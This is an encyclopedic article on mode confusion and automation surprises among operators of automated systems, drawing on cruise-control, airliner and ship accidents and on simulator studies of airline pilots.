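# Automation surprises and mode confusion in operators of complex automated systems

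## What modes, mode errors and automation surprises are

Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode an automated system is in, or about what that mode does. An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Both can occur while every part of the equipment works as its designers intended. Most of the research comes from airliner cockpits, but the same problems affect medical devices, weapons, cars and television remote controls.

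Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analysed an incident Degani had with his car's cruise control. He was driving on a highway on a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 mph, and set the cruise control to that speed. A few minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up. He pressed the gas pedal, which overrides the cruise control, and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and nothing in the car indicated it. The exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a usually busy intersection. He lifted his foot to let the car coast. Just below 40 mph the cruise control became active again, the car jolted, and he lost control of it as it entered the intersection, which was empty at that hour.

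Andre and Degani describe five states of car and driver together:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed in memory, but disengaged | Controls the speed |
| 4 | On, with a speed in memory, and engaged | Overrides it with the gas pedal |
| 5 | On, with a speed in memory, engaged and active | Idle |

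Pressing the set-speed button takes the car from level 2 straight to level 5. Pressing the gas pedal moves it to level 4. Pressing the brake moves it to level 3, and the resume button then returns it to level 5. The driver's actions trigger all of these changes immediately. Only the change from level 4 to level 5 happens by itself, when the car's speed falls to the set speed.

So when a driver lifts their foot off the accelerator at 60 mph, the car keeps slowing down at level 2, but at level 4 it slows to 40 mph and holds that speed. The switches are in the same positions in both cases, so the driver can't tell from them which will happen. Andre and Degani conclude that this would be true even for a driver who understood cruise controls perfectly. Their argument depends on a standard they set for designers, that people should be able to tell a machine's state from its display without having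 to remember what they did earlier. Degani could in principle have remembered, but ten miles of uneventful driving is a fair illustration of why someone would want that standard.

### The terms

A mode is a setting or state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define it as the system's "manner of behavior". A component can be in only one of its modes at a time, so a full description of a complex system's state has to list the active mode of every component. Three components with four modes each allow up to 64 combinations. Air-defence weapons, for example, have a semi-automatic engagement mode, in which the system fires only after an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

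A person makes a mode error when they take an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Andre and Degani give the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the "VCR" button to start a film, the telephone rings, and they press "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in VCR mode and "mute" is a television command. The remote has no display to show its mode, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

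Mode confusion, mode errors and automation surprises are easy to mix up because they often occur together. Confusion is a false belief, a mode error is an action, and a surprise is an event. Degani's false belief did no harm while he drove at 60 mph. It led to a mode error when he lifted his foot, and the surprise came some seconds later, when the car stopped slowing down. They don't always occur in this sequence. Automation that changes mode by itself can surprise a person who has touched nothing, and a mode error can go unnoticed if both modes happen to give the same result. Andre and Degani complained in 1997 that "automation surprise" was a common phrase with a poor definition. The term is hard to define partly because it depends on what somebody expected, and flight recorders don't store expectations.

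Mode awareness is knowing the current mode and being able to anticipate the next one and its effects. It requires general knowledge of how the system works and information about its current state. The general knowledge is part of the operator's mental model, which is the set of beliefs about how the system works that the operator uses to predict its behaviour. Degani presumably had a good mental model of his cruise control, since he later published a diagram of it, but he did not know its current state that night.

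Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes when needed. A driver with active cruise control does this for speed, and an airline pilot does it for much of a flight. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, calls this being "on the loop", as opposed to being "in the loop" with direct control or "out of the loop" with none. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) illustrates the difference with a coffee maker on a timer. Its owner is out of the loop and can sleep through the night. An owner who had to supervise the machine would get little sleep, and would need an indication of its current state, training in the sequence of states, and some idea of when the next change was due and what might prevent it.

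### Three questions and three sources of trouble

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported that the pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aeroplane but had mixed views on how automation affected their workload and errors. Human-factors writers credit this work with three questions that pilots ask about their automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) added questions paraphrased from pilots, including "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

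Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to three sources, which roughly match Wiener's questions. Operators may misidentify the current mode and so be wrong about what the system is doing. They may know the mode but misunderstand how the system behaves in it, which leaves them asking why it did that. Or they may fail to predict the consequences of the next mode change. The match is only rough because a pilot who asks "why did it do that?" may have misread the mode. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because they call for different remedies. A clearer display helps an operator who has misidentified the mode, but it does much less for one who reads the mode's name correctly and misunderstands what the mode does. That operator needs better training or a simpler mode.

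Some automation surprises occur when an expected change does not happen. Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983. In his account, this probably happened in part because the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode, in which the autopilot holds a compass direction, instead of switching to navigation mode, in which it follows the programmed route.

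### Equipment failure, over-reliance and lapses of vigilance

Operators also have problems with automation that do not involve modes. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) collects accidents and incidents that help distinguish these problems from mode-related ones.

In an equipment failure, the machine does not work as designed. Shortly after a Swift Aire Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles, an automatic device feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow. The device was designed to do this when an engine lost power, but the engine had not lost power. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific with loss of life. The automation did something the crew did not expect, but unlike in Degani's case, a repair would have prevented it.

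An entry that would be wrong in any mode is not a mode error. Wiener and Curry, for example, describe a crew that entered a northern latitude for the navigation system's starting position when the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere.

Over-reliance is trust in automation beyond what its performance justifies. An over-reliant operator may know exactly which mode the system is in and what that mode does, yet still fail to check the result. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment is the most dangerous. Operators of unreliable equipment expect malfunctions and become good at handling them, but when equipment fails only occasionally, operators come to see it as highly reliable and are unprepared for its failures. Wiener and Curry offered this as a plausible guess, without data.

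A lapse of vigilance is a failure to keep watching. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, treated it as a limit of human attention, not a fault of character. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An inattentive operator can miss a mode change, but an attentive one can be confused as well. Degani, for example, would have learned nothing more by watching his cruise-control switches for the whole length of the ramp.

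Accidents often combine these. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 approaching Miami found that a landing-gear light had failed to come on. They flew level at 2,000 feet on autopilot while they tried to fix the problem, and the captain and first officer became absorbed in taking the bulb fitting apart and reassembling it. The autopilot disengaged, the aircraft began a slow descending spiral, and an altitude alert sounded, but nobody in the cockpit noticed any of this before the aircraft hit the ground. Wiener and Curry reasonably classify the accident as a failure to monitor. It also involved mode confusion, since the crew evidently believed that the autopilot was still holding their altitude, and over-reliance, since they left the flying to it.

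Automation that works correctly can also hide a fault elsewhere. Bainbridge points out that a control system that keeps correcting for a developing problem hides the trend from the operator until it is beyond control. Woods and Sarter give the example of an autopilot that silently compensates for uneven lift caused by ice or engine trouble. When it reaches the limit of what it can correct, the crew is surprised and has to take over late and unprepared.

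Brief reports seldom allow such fine distinctions. In one incident that Wiener and Curry took from a cockpit newsletter, an aircraft in navigation mode turned more than 45 degrees in the wrong direction over a checkpoint before the pilot acted. Wiener and Curry could not determine how much to blame the hardware, the way the crew had set it up, or the crew's expectations of it. Any count of automation surprises based on such reports is subject to the same uncertainty.

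The sorting matters partly because it is easy to blame the operator when nothing broke. Woods and Sarter argue that a mode error takes both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes. They are replying to a writer they quote, La Burthe, who attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to clear misuse of automation. The cruise control example supports their argument, because Degani forgot something that the car could have displayed with one small lamp.

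### How the idea developed

The concept of mode error began with simple devices and research on absent-mindedness. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, in which people did something they did not intend. In many, habit took over, as when someone who meant to stop at the fish store drove straight home. He classed mode errors separately, as cases where a person misjudges the situation and then does what would have been appropriate had the judgement been correct. In one of his examples, a user of an experimental text editor who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode would destroy the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage.

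The text editor also made mode errors easy to study in a laboratory. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* describes experiments in which an error meant trying to navigate in insert mode or to insert text in command mode. People changed mode with either the keyboard or a foot pedal, with or without a visual indication of the mode. Both the pedal and the visual indication reduced errors, but the pedal reduced them more. Because only the feedback varied, while the kind of people and task stayed the same, these results are good evidence that a device's design affects how often its users make mode errors.

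In these devices the user changes the mode and then loses track of it. Wiener and Curry were concerned with a different kind of work, in which automation controls the aircraft and the pilot monitors and supervises. They argued that the question was now whether a cockpit function should be automated, not whether it could be. They also left open whether an automatic system that changes its own configuration should make the change and inform the operator, or wait until the operator has acknowledged it. Later research took up this question at length.

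Bainbridge, drawing mostly on examples from industrial process control, explained why the supervisor's job is harder than it looks. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever can be automated and leave operators an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, typically monitoring and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use, and a detailed sense of what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to build. She noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire this sense, but an operator who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time. This is the reasoning behind her best-known irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be.

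Wiener's cockpit studies then made it hard to blame the trouble on poor equipment. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, he reported that the new systems worked "as advertised" and were highly reliable, but created opportunities for new and more serious kinds of human error.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods brought these lines of work together. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they drew on their studies of airline pilots, including simulator experiments, to argue that Norman's concept of mode error was too narrow for highly autonomous systems. Such a system can make an uncommanded mode change, triggered by the situation or by a protection limit, with no direct operator command at that moment. The supervisor then has to keep track of the automation's changes as well as their own. In their 1998 paper, they concluded that surprises are most likely when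 three conditions meet: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Degani's cruise control met only two of these conditions, assuming he knew how it worked, and only one of its mode changes could happen by itself.

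## How automation changes mode without the operator noticing

An airliner has many more mode changes that can happen by themselves than Degani's car, which had only one. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes Boeing researchers who estimate that a typical airliner has about 25 modes. Thrust modes govern the engines, lateral modes steer, and vertical modes control climb and descent. Short text labels on the main flight display name the modes in use.

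In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe argue that pilots need to understand what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or fails to reach that target. The label gives only the mode's name, so pilots have to remember the rest. How much they have to remember depends on how the mode changed.

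| Cause of the change | Trigger | What the display shows | What the operator must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | The operator presses a button or turns a knob | The name of the new mode | What the mode ignores |
| Reaching a target | The aircraft gets close to a set altitude or course | A new label, which may flash | When the change comes, and which inputs stop working after it |
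| Protection limit | Speed, bank or height crosses a set value | A message, or nothing | That the limit exists, and what the automation gives up to respect it |
| Armed mode engages | A condition that the mode was waiting for comes true | The label changes from "armed" to "engaged" | The condition, and what happens if it never comes true |
| Side effect | The operator changes some other setting | A new label, perhaps for a function the operator was not attending to | Which settings are linked |
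| Loss of a sensor | A signal fails or becomes invalid | Anything from a loud alarm to a few small letters | What the automation falls back on |

Even a direct command can surprise the operator. In a 2007 report that Rosenkrans collected, a Boeing 757 crew had clearance for an approach and selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to a chosen altitude but ignores any altitude restrictions on the way. The aircraft had descended to about 9,400 feet, just short of a point it had to cross at 10,000 feet or above, when the captain told the first officer to pull up. A DC-9 first officer who was cleaning the controls with a wet wipe accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb.

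Automation can change mode when it reaches a target. In an example from Mauro and colleagues, an aircraft is climbing to an assigned altitude, and as it gets close, the autopilot switches to a capture mode that levels it off. Just then, air traffic control assigns a lower altitude. The pilot enters it, but the autopilot doesn't respond to the new altitude in capture mode, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. The height at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and energy, so pilots can't memorize it, and the display only sometimes announces the switch.

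Protection limits can override a command or delay it. An autopilot with speed protection, for example, may stop holding the selected rate of climb to keep the aircraft from getting too slow. Mauro and colleagues describe a pilot who takes off towards a hill, engages the autopilot and immediately selects a heading that would turn the aircraft away. The aircraft continues straight ahead because the autopilot does not allow turns below a certain height. In most aircraft the display doesn't show that height and the crew can't change it. A pilot flying by hand has no such restriction, so ordinary flying experience would not suggest it.

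An armed mode stays inactive until its condition is met. A pilot approaching a runway may fly a heading with the localizer mode armed, so that the autopilot will turn onto the runway's radio beam when the aircraft reaches it. On a generic display that Rosenkrans reproduces, armed modes are white and engaged modes are green. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers to signal the moment of engagement more noticeably, such as with a box that flashes for ten seconds. A flashing box would not have helped the crew of Korean Air Lines flight 007 because, in Barshi's account, the expected engagement never happened.

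Side effects are harder to follow because the operator acts on one thing and another changes. In 1979 an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg. According to the accident report that Rosenkrans quotes, the captain may have pulled a knob, deliberately or not, while setting a speed for the autothrottle, which controls engine power. This would have switched the autothrottle to holding airspeed. The autopilot, which had been holding airspeed by raising and lowering the nose, would have reverted to holding a rate of climb. At high altitude the engines couldn't sustain that rate, so the autopilot kept raising the nose.

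Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover such changes from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the display. The DC-9 crew noticed the climb when an altitude alert went off. In another of Rosenkrans's cases, a Boeing 737 flew through another aircraft's wake and its roll mode changed from following a selected heading to control wheel steering. The aircraft went about 70 degrees off course, and neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them. Both crews had room to recover, but a crew close to the ground may not.

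### How configurations multiply

A system with ten independent settings, each with two positions, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations, and each added setting doubles that number. The number of possible changes grows even faster. An operator can flip any one of the ten settings in each configuration, which makes 10,240 possible single steps. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 170 hours.

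The total is lower in practice because modes are not independent. For instance, only one vertical mode can normally be engaged at a time. If an aircraft's 25 modes were divided into 7 for thrust, 8 lateral and 10 vertical, and one from each group were always engaged, there would be 560 combinations. Designers also forbid some combinations, such as the autopilot and the autothrottle both controlling the same speed. But to enforce such a rule, the system has to change one setting when the operator changes another, and the DC-10's reversion seems to be a side effect of this kind. Nobody can train for every combination, which is one reason designers use formal checks to search for the troublesome ones.

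### Air Inter 148: one number with two meanings

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night. The approach had no radio beam to guide the descent, so the crew had to set it themselves. A button on the autopilot's control panel switched between two modes, one for setting the angle of descent and the other for setting the vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and the same small display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

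The approach required a descent angle of about 3.3 degrees, which at the aircraft's speed is roughly 800 feet per minute. The aircraft began its descent at the right place, but at about 3,300 feet per minute. The crew did not correct the descent rate, and about a minute later the aircraft hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The French commission of inquiry established the rate of descent and the crew's failure to correct it, but how the rate came to be selected is an inference. Rosenkrans quotes a sentence from the accident report that attributes it to "an unintentional command on the part of the crew", who were wrong about the selected mode. In its conclusions, the commission was more guarded and said the investigation had not determined the reason with certainty. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or entered the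 wrong value, and it considered a fault in the control panel highly unlikely but did not rule it out. The match between 3.3 and 33 is strong circumstantial evidence for mode confusion, since an unrelated fault would have had to produce that number by chance.

Other causes made the error fatal. The crew changed their plan for the approach late, after ambiguous exchanges with air traffic control, and then had too much to do at once. Both pilots concentrated on lining up with the runway and left the descent to the autopilot. They communicated little and omitted required callouts and height checks. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them in time. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, which makes it much harder to mistake for an angle.

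### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana flight 214 had a clear view of the runway at San Francisco, but their Boeing 777 was too high. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the type, and the pilot monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what followed.

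1. The pilot flying set 3,000 feet on the control panel, the altitude to climb to if they had to abandon the landing.
2. Less than a minute later, wanting to descend faster, he selected flight level change. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the automation began to climb towards it.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle in HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed.
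4. He pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended with its engines at idle and lost speed.
5. At 500 feet the speed happened to be exactly right, at 137 knots, but it was still falling. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have been correct.
6. The crew became aware at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. They began a go-around only below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

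The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB, explains the HOLD mode in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. On older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust temporarily had to disengage the autothrottle. Boeing added HOLD so that pilots could just move the levers. While HOLD is active, the autothrottle's motors are disconnected and the thrust stays where the pilot puts it. "HOLD" appears in green in front of each pilot. The label is unfortunate because a pilot who expects the autothrottle to hold the speed could read it as confirmation.

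The 777 also had a feature that pilots called "wakeup". If the speed fell below a threshold for one second, an inactive autothrottle would engage and restore the speed. With the landing flaps set, the threshold was 8 knots below the reference landing speed. But wakeup did not work in HOLD. Informa Markets quotes an NTSB finding that, if it had worked, it would probably have increased power about 20 seconds before impact.

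The crew had lost speed control as a side effect of an earlier action, and they came close to leaving HOLD and regaining it by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed to its speed mode and maintained 137 knots, but the two switches were never off together.

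The sequence of modes is well established, but the pilots' thinking is less certain. Cox reports that all three pilots in the cockpit told investigators they believed the autothrottle should have maintained the speed, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot flying had a faulty mental model of the system. This account rests on interviews after the crash, but it fits what the pilots did. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation was more tentative about the wrong mode selection, saying the pilot "apparently forgot" the 3,000-foot setting. The pilot flying did not announce the new mode, and the NTSB judged that the other pilot missed it partly because he was probably busy with the flaps.

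Cox notes that one Asiana instructor had seen wakeup fail to engage in this way several times and had taught his students, including this pilot, about it. But Asiana never put the warning in its manuals, Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and the simulator session on wakeup did not demonstrate it.

The NTSB also blamed the crew's management of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed, and the late go-around. Contributing factors included fatigue, inadequate supervision, and too little training in visual approaches. Asiana encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, so they had little practice at flying by hand. The low-airspeed warning was designed for cruising flight and was ineffective this close to landing. Cox finds the crew's inaction harder to explain than their misunderstanding, since they could see for 28 seconds that the speed was below target. Even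 without knowing about HOLD, they could have saved the aircraft by pushing the levers forward at 500 feet.

### Royal Majesty: navigation without satellites

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, carrying 1,509 people. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a GPS antenna cable that had come loose.

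Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not properly account for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship off its route for the rest of the voyage, while the positions displayed on the bridge continued to look normal.

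The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, then continuously displayed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The installers had left the receiver's external alarm connection unused.

The autopilot should have caught the problem, but the companies that made the autopilot and the receiver had different ideas of how a receiver should report a failure. Raytheon, which made the receiver, labelled its data as GPS data in both modes and marked dead-reckoning positions with a code for "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the code. Each approach made sense on its own, but together they allowed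 the autopilot to treat dead reckoning as satellite navigation.

A second safeguard also failed. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed sensor, the two positions had the same errors and nearly matched, so the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

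The officers' own checks had the same weakness, because they plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour using coordinates from the GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position when the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found that their positions differed by about a mile. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position, and the NTSB concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking.

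The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. He couldn't see it because of the sun's glare, but accepted it as the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles away. On the next watch, the second officer did not find the following buoy, but told the master he had seen it because the GPS showed the ship on track. He took no action when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The ship grounded at 22:25.

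A recorder on the bridge logged the receiver's course and speed data, so the loose cable and the time of the mode change are well established. Nobody knows why the cable came loose, though crew members had painted it at least twice and could have tripped over it. The NTSB also had to infer why nobody noticed "SOL" and "DR" for more than 34 hours. All the officers knew what the letters meant, but they testified that they had not seen them on this voyage. The NTSB found in tests that the display worked, so it concluded that the officers had read the coordinates without attending to the letters beside them.

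The crew's experience with earlier GPS trouble probably contributed. The radar map had jumped about and the loud alarm had usually gone off. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to depend on the alarm and stopped checking the receiver, a pattern that Wiener and Curry had called primary/backup inversion. If that is right, the crew had learned from the earlier failures to expect a GPS failure to be obvious.

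Several causes had little to do with modes. The second officer and chief officer neglected basic watchkeeping, and the second officer also misinformed the master. The owner had not bought the formal training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The depth sounder's alarm was still set to zero, its harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres under the keel. At 3 metres, it might have warned the officers up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

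### The 737 MAX: a function the manuals left out

Pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had no entry to look up for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), whereas officers on the Royal Majesty could have looked up "DR". Boeing added this software function to compensate for the MAX's engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s and affected the aircraft's handling when the nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

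MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and no label on the display showed when it was active. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling back on the column interrupts other automatic nose-down trim on a 737 but did not stop MCAS, so experience on earlier versions of the aircraft was misleading.

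Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning began to shake the captain's control column around lift-off, and the crew also had warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. When they raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. It stopped when they extended the flaps and resumed when they raised them again. Extending the flaps had turned MCAS off, but the crew had no way of knowing this. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

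The flight recorders established this sequence, which Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, set out in its 2019 final report. The committee concluded that the absence of MCAS from the manuals and training had made it harder for the crew to respond. Any account of what the crew believed is an inference from their words and actions. The committee also inferred that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor before technicians fitted it to the aircraft.

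Boeing had reasoned that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, switching off the electric trim and turning a wheel by hand, would deal with it. The aircraft's previous flight, the night before, gives this some support, because a different crew had the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely at their destination. But the procedure worked only if a crew recognised the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The fault didn't look much like one, because the movement was intermittent, stopped whenever the pilot trimmed, and came amid several other warnings.

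After the accident, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for handling the fault, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings shortly after take-off. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew did use the cutout switches. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move the stabiliser enough by hand. The recorded data indicate that they restored electric power to the trim. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

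Mode confusion explains less of this second accident, because the crew applied a remedy that fitted the problem. Both accidents started with false sensor data, so they were partly equipment failures, although the software responded to the data as designed. Boeing had let a single sensor trigger a powerful function and had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, because an error in Boeing's software tied it to an optional display. In the Lion Air case, the KNKT also criticised maintenance, the reporting of the previous night's fault and the crew's coordination.

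Investigators still disagree about parts of the Ethiopian accident. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the false readings to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB thought it more likely that something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, also objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their management of speed and thrust.

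## What pilots know about their automation and what they look at

In a simulator, researchers can give every pilot the same problem and ask what they expect to happen, whereas accident investigators have to infer what a crew believed from recordings, wreckage and sometimes interviews. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, used the simulator method with airline pilots on the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can fly a programmed route with little help from the crew.

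Sarter and Woods first surveyed Boeing 737 pilots at one airline to find out which situations were worth testing. Wiener had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The 737 pilots responded similarly to the same two statements, and Sarter and Woods also asked them to describe their surprises.

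The most troublesome mode was vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates a climb or descent path and then flies it. Thirty-eight reports concerned how it calculates and follows that path, including nine in which the aircraft failed to start descending at the planned point. Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes, most often speed protection overriding a selected rate of climb or descent.

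One crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

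Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire replied, and those with problems to report may have been more likely to do so. The replies are therefore better evidence of the kinds of trouble pilots have than of how often they have it. Sarter also watched ten crews in conversion training for the 737-300. They learned the standard tasks quickly, but late in training they had the same kinds of difficulty that the experienced pilots had reported.

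### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then designed a 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around these difficulties. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, in a fixed trainer with working 737-300 instruments. Fourteen were experienced on the type, and six were about to finish their conversion training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. In quiet moments, the researchers asked the pilot what the automation would do next, or how he or she would handle an event there was no time to simulate.

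The take-off test depended on how the autothrottle behaves before and after 64 knots. At the start of the take-off run, it pushes the thrust levers forward to the take-off setting, and the display shows "N1". At 64 knots the label changes to "THR HOLD", and from then on the pilot can move the levers by hand. If a pilot trying to stop the aircraft before 64 knots pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again.

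Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the levers back, use reverse thrust and brake by hand, and did not mention the autothrottle. When asked about it directly, three of the 16 realised they had left it out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would think of doing this in a real emergency. The other four pilots disconnected the autothrottle immediately, but one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure, and he did not know what would happen otherwise.

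The pilots only described what they would do, so this was a test of their knowledge and can't be used to estimate how many aborted take-offs would go wrong. A pilot might feel the levers moving and push back, but would have only a few seconds to do so.

The researchers also asked which mode labels the pilots expected to see during the take-off run. Of the 20 pilots, five named both "N1" and "THR HOLD", twelve named one of them, and three could not predict any. Only one predicted the whole sequence. These pilots saw the sequence on every automatic take-off, but they had seldom needed to know it, because a normal take-off works even if the pilot can't name the labels.

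The next test concerned the approach. In approach mode the autopilot follows the runway's localizer beam and the glideslope, a second beam that sets the angle of descent. Once the autopilot has captured both, a pilot can leave approach mode in only three ways:

- press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers
- switch off the autopilot and both flight directors
- retune the navigation radio.

Only three of the 20 pilots knew all three methods, and another three knew two. Seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. The other seven knew no correct method. Six pilots thought they could press the approach button again, and five thought they could select another vertical mode, such as altitude hold. Neither works on this aircraft, though these are reasonable guesses, because many devices switch off with a second press of the same button.

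The survey had already produced a real case in which a controller told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left to avoid other traffic. The crew tried altitude hold and then heading select, but neither would engage, so they eventually turned off all the automation. If the controller had been trying to prevent a collision, the failed attempts could have used up the time available.

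In the third test, the researchers made the glideslope signal fail at about 3,000 feet. On this aircraft, a failure at that height removes the glideslope indicator and the flight director's guidance bars from the main display, and the aircraft keeps descending at its current rate. The only warning flag appears on a small standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the symbols had been. A normal descent from 3,000 feet to the runway takes only about four minutes. The researchers did not time the delays, so "several minutes" is the observer's impression.

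Once the pilots had noticed the failure, the researchers asked about its consequences, and 54% answered correctly. Only 15% knew that both autopilots would disconnect if the signal failed below 1,500 feet. These percentages can't come from all 20 pilots, because 54% of 20 is not a whole number. They would fit seven and two pilots out of 13.

The same pilots were competent at routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of them. Experience made a large difference on only three tasks. For example, nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew what the automation would do if they selected too steep a climb, but none of the six trainees did. Five of the trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the experienced pilots.

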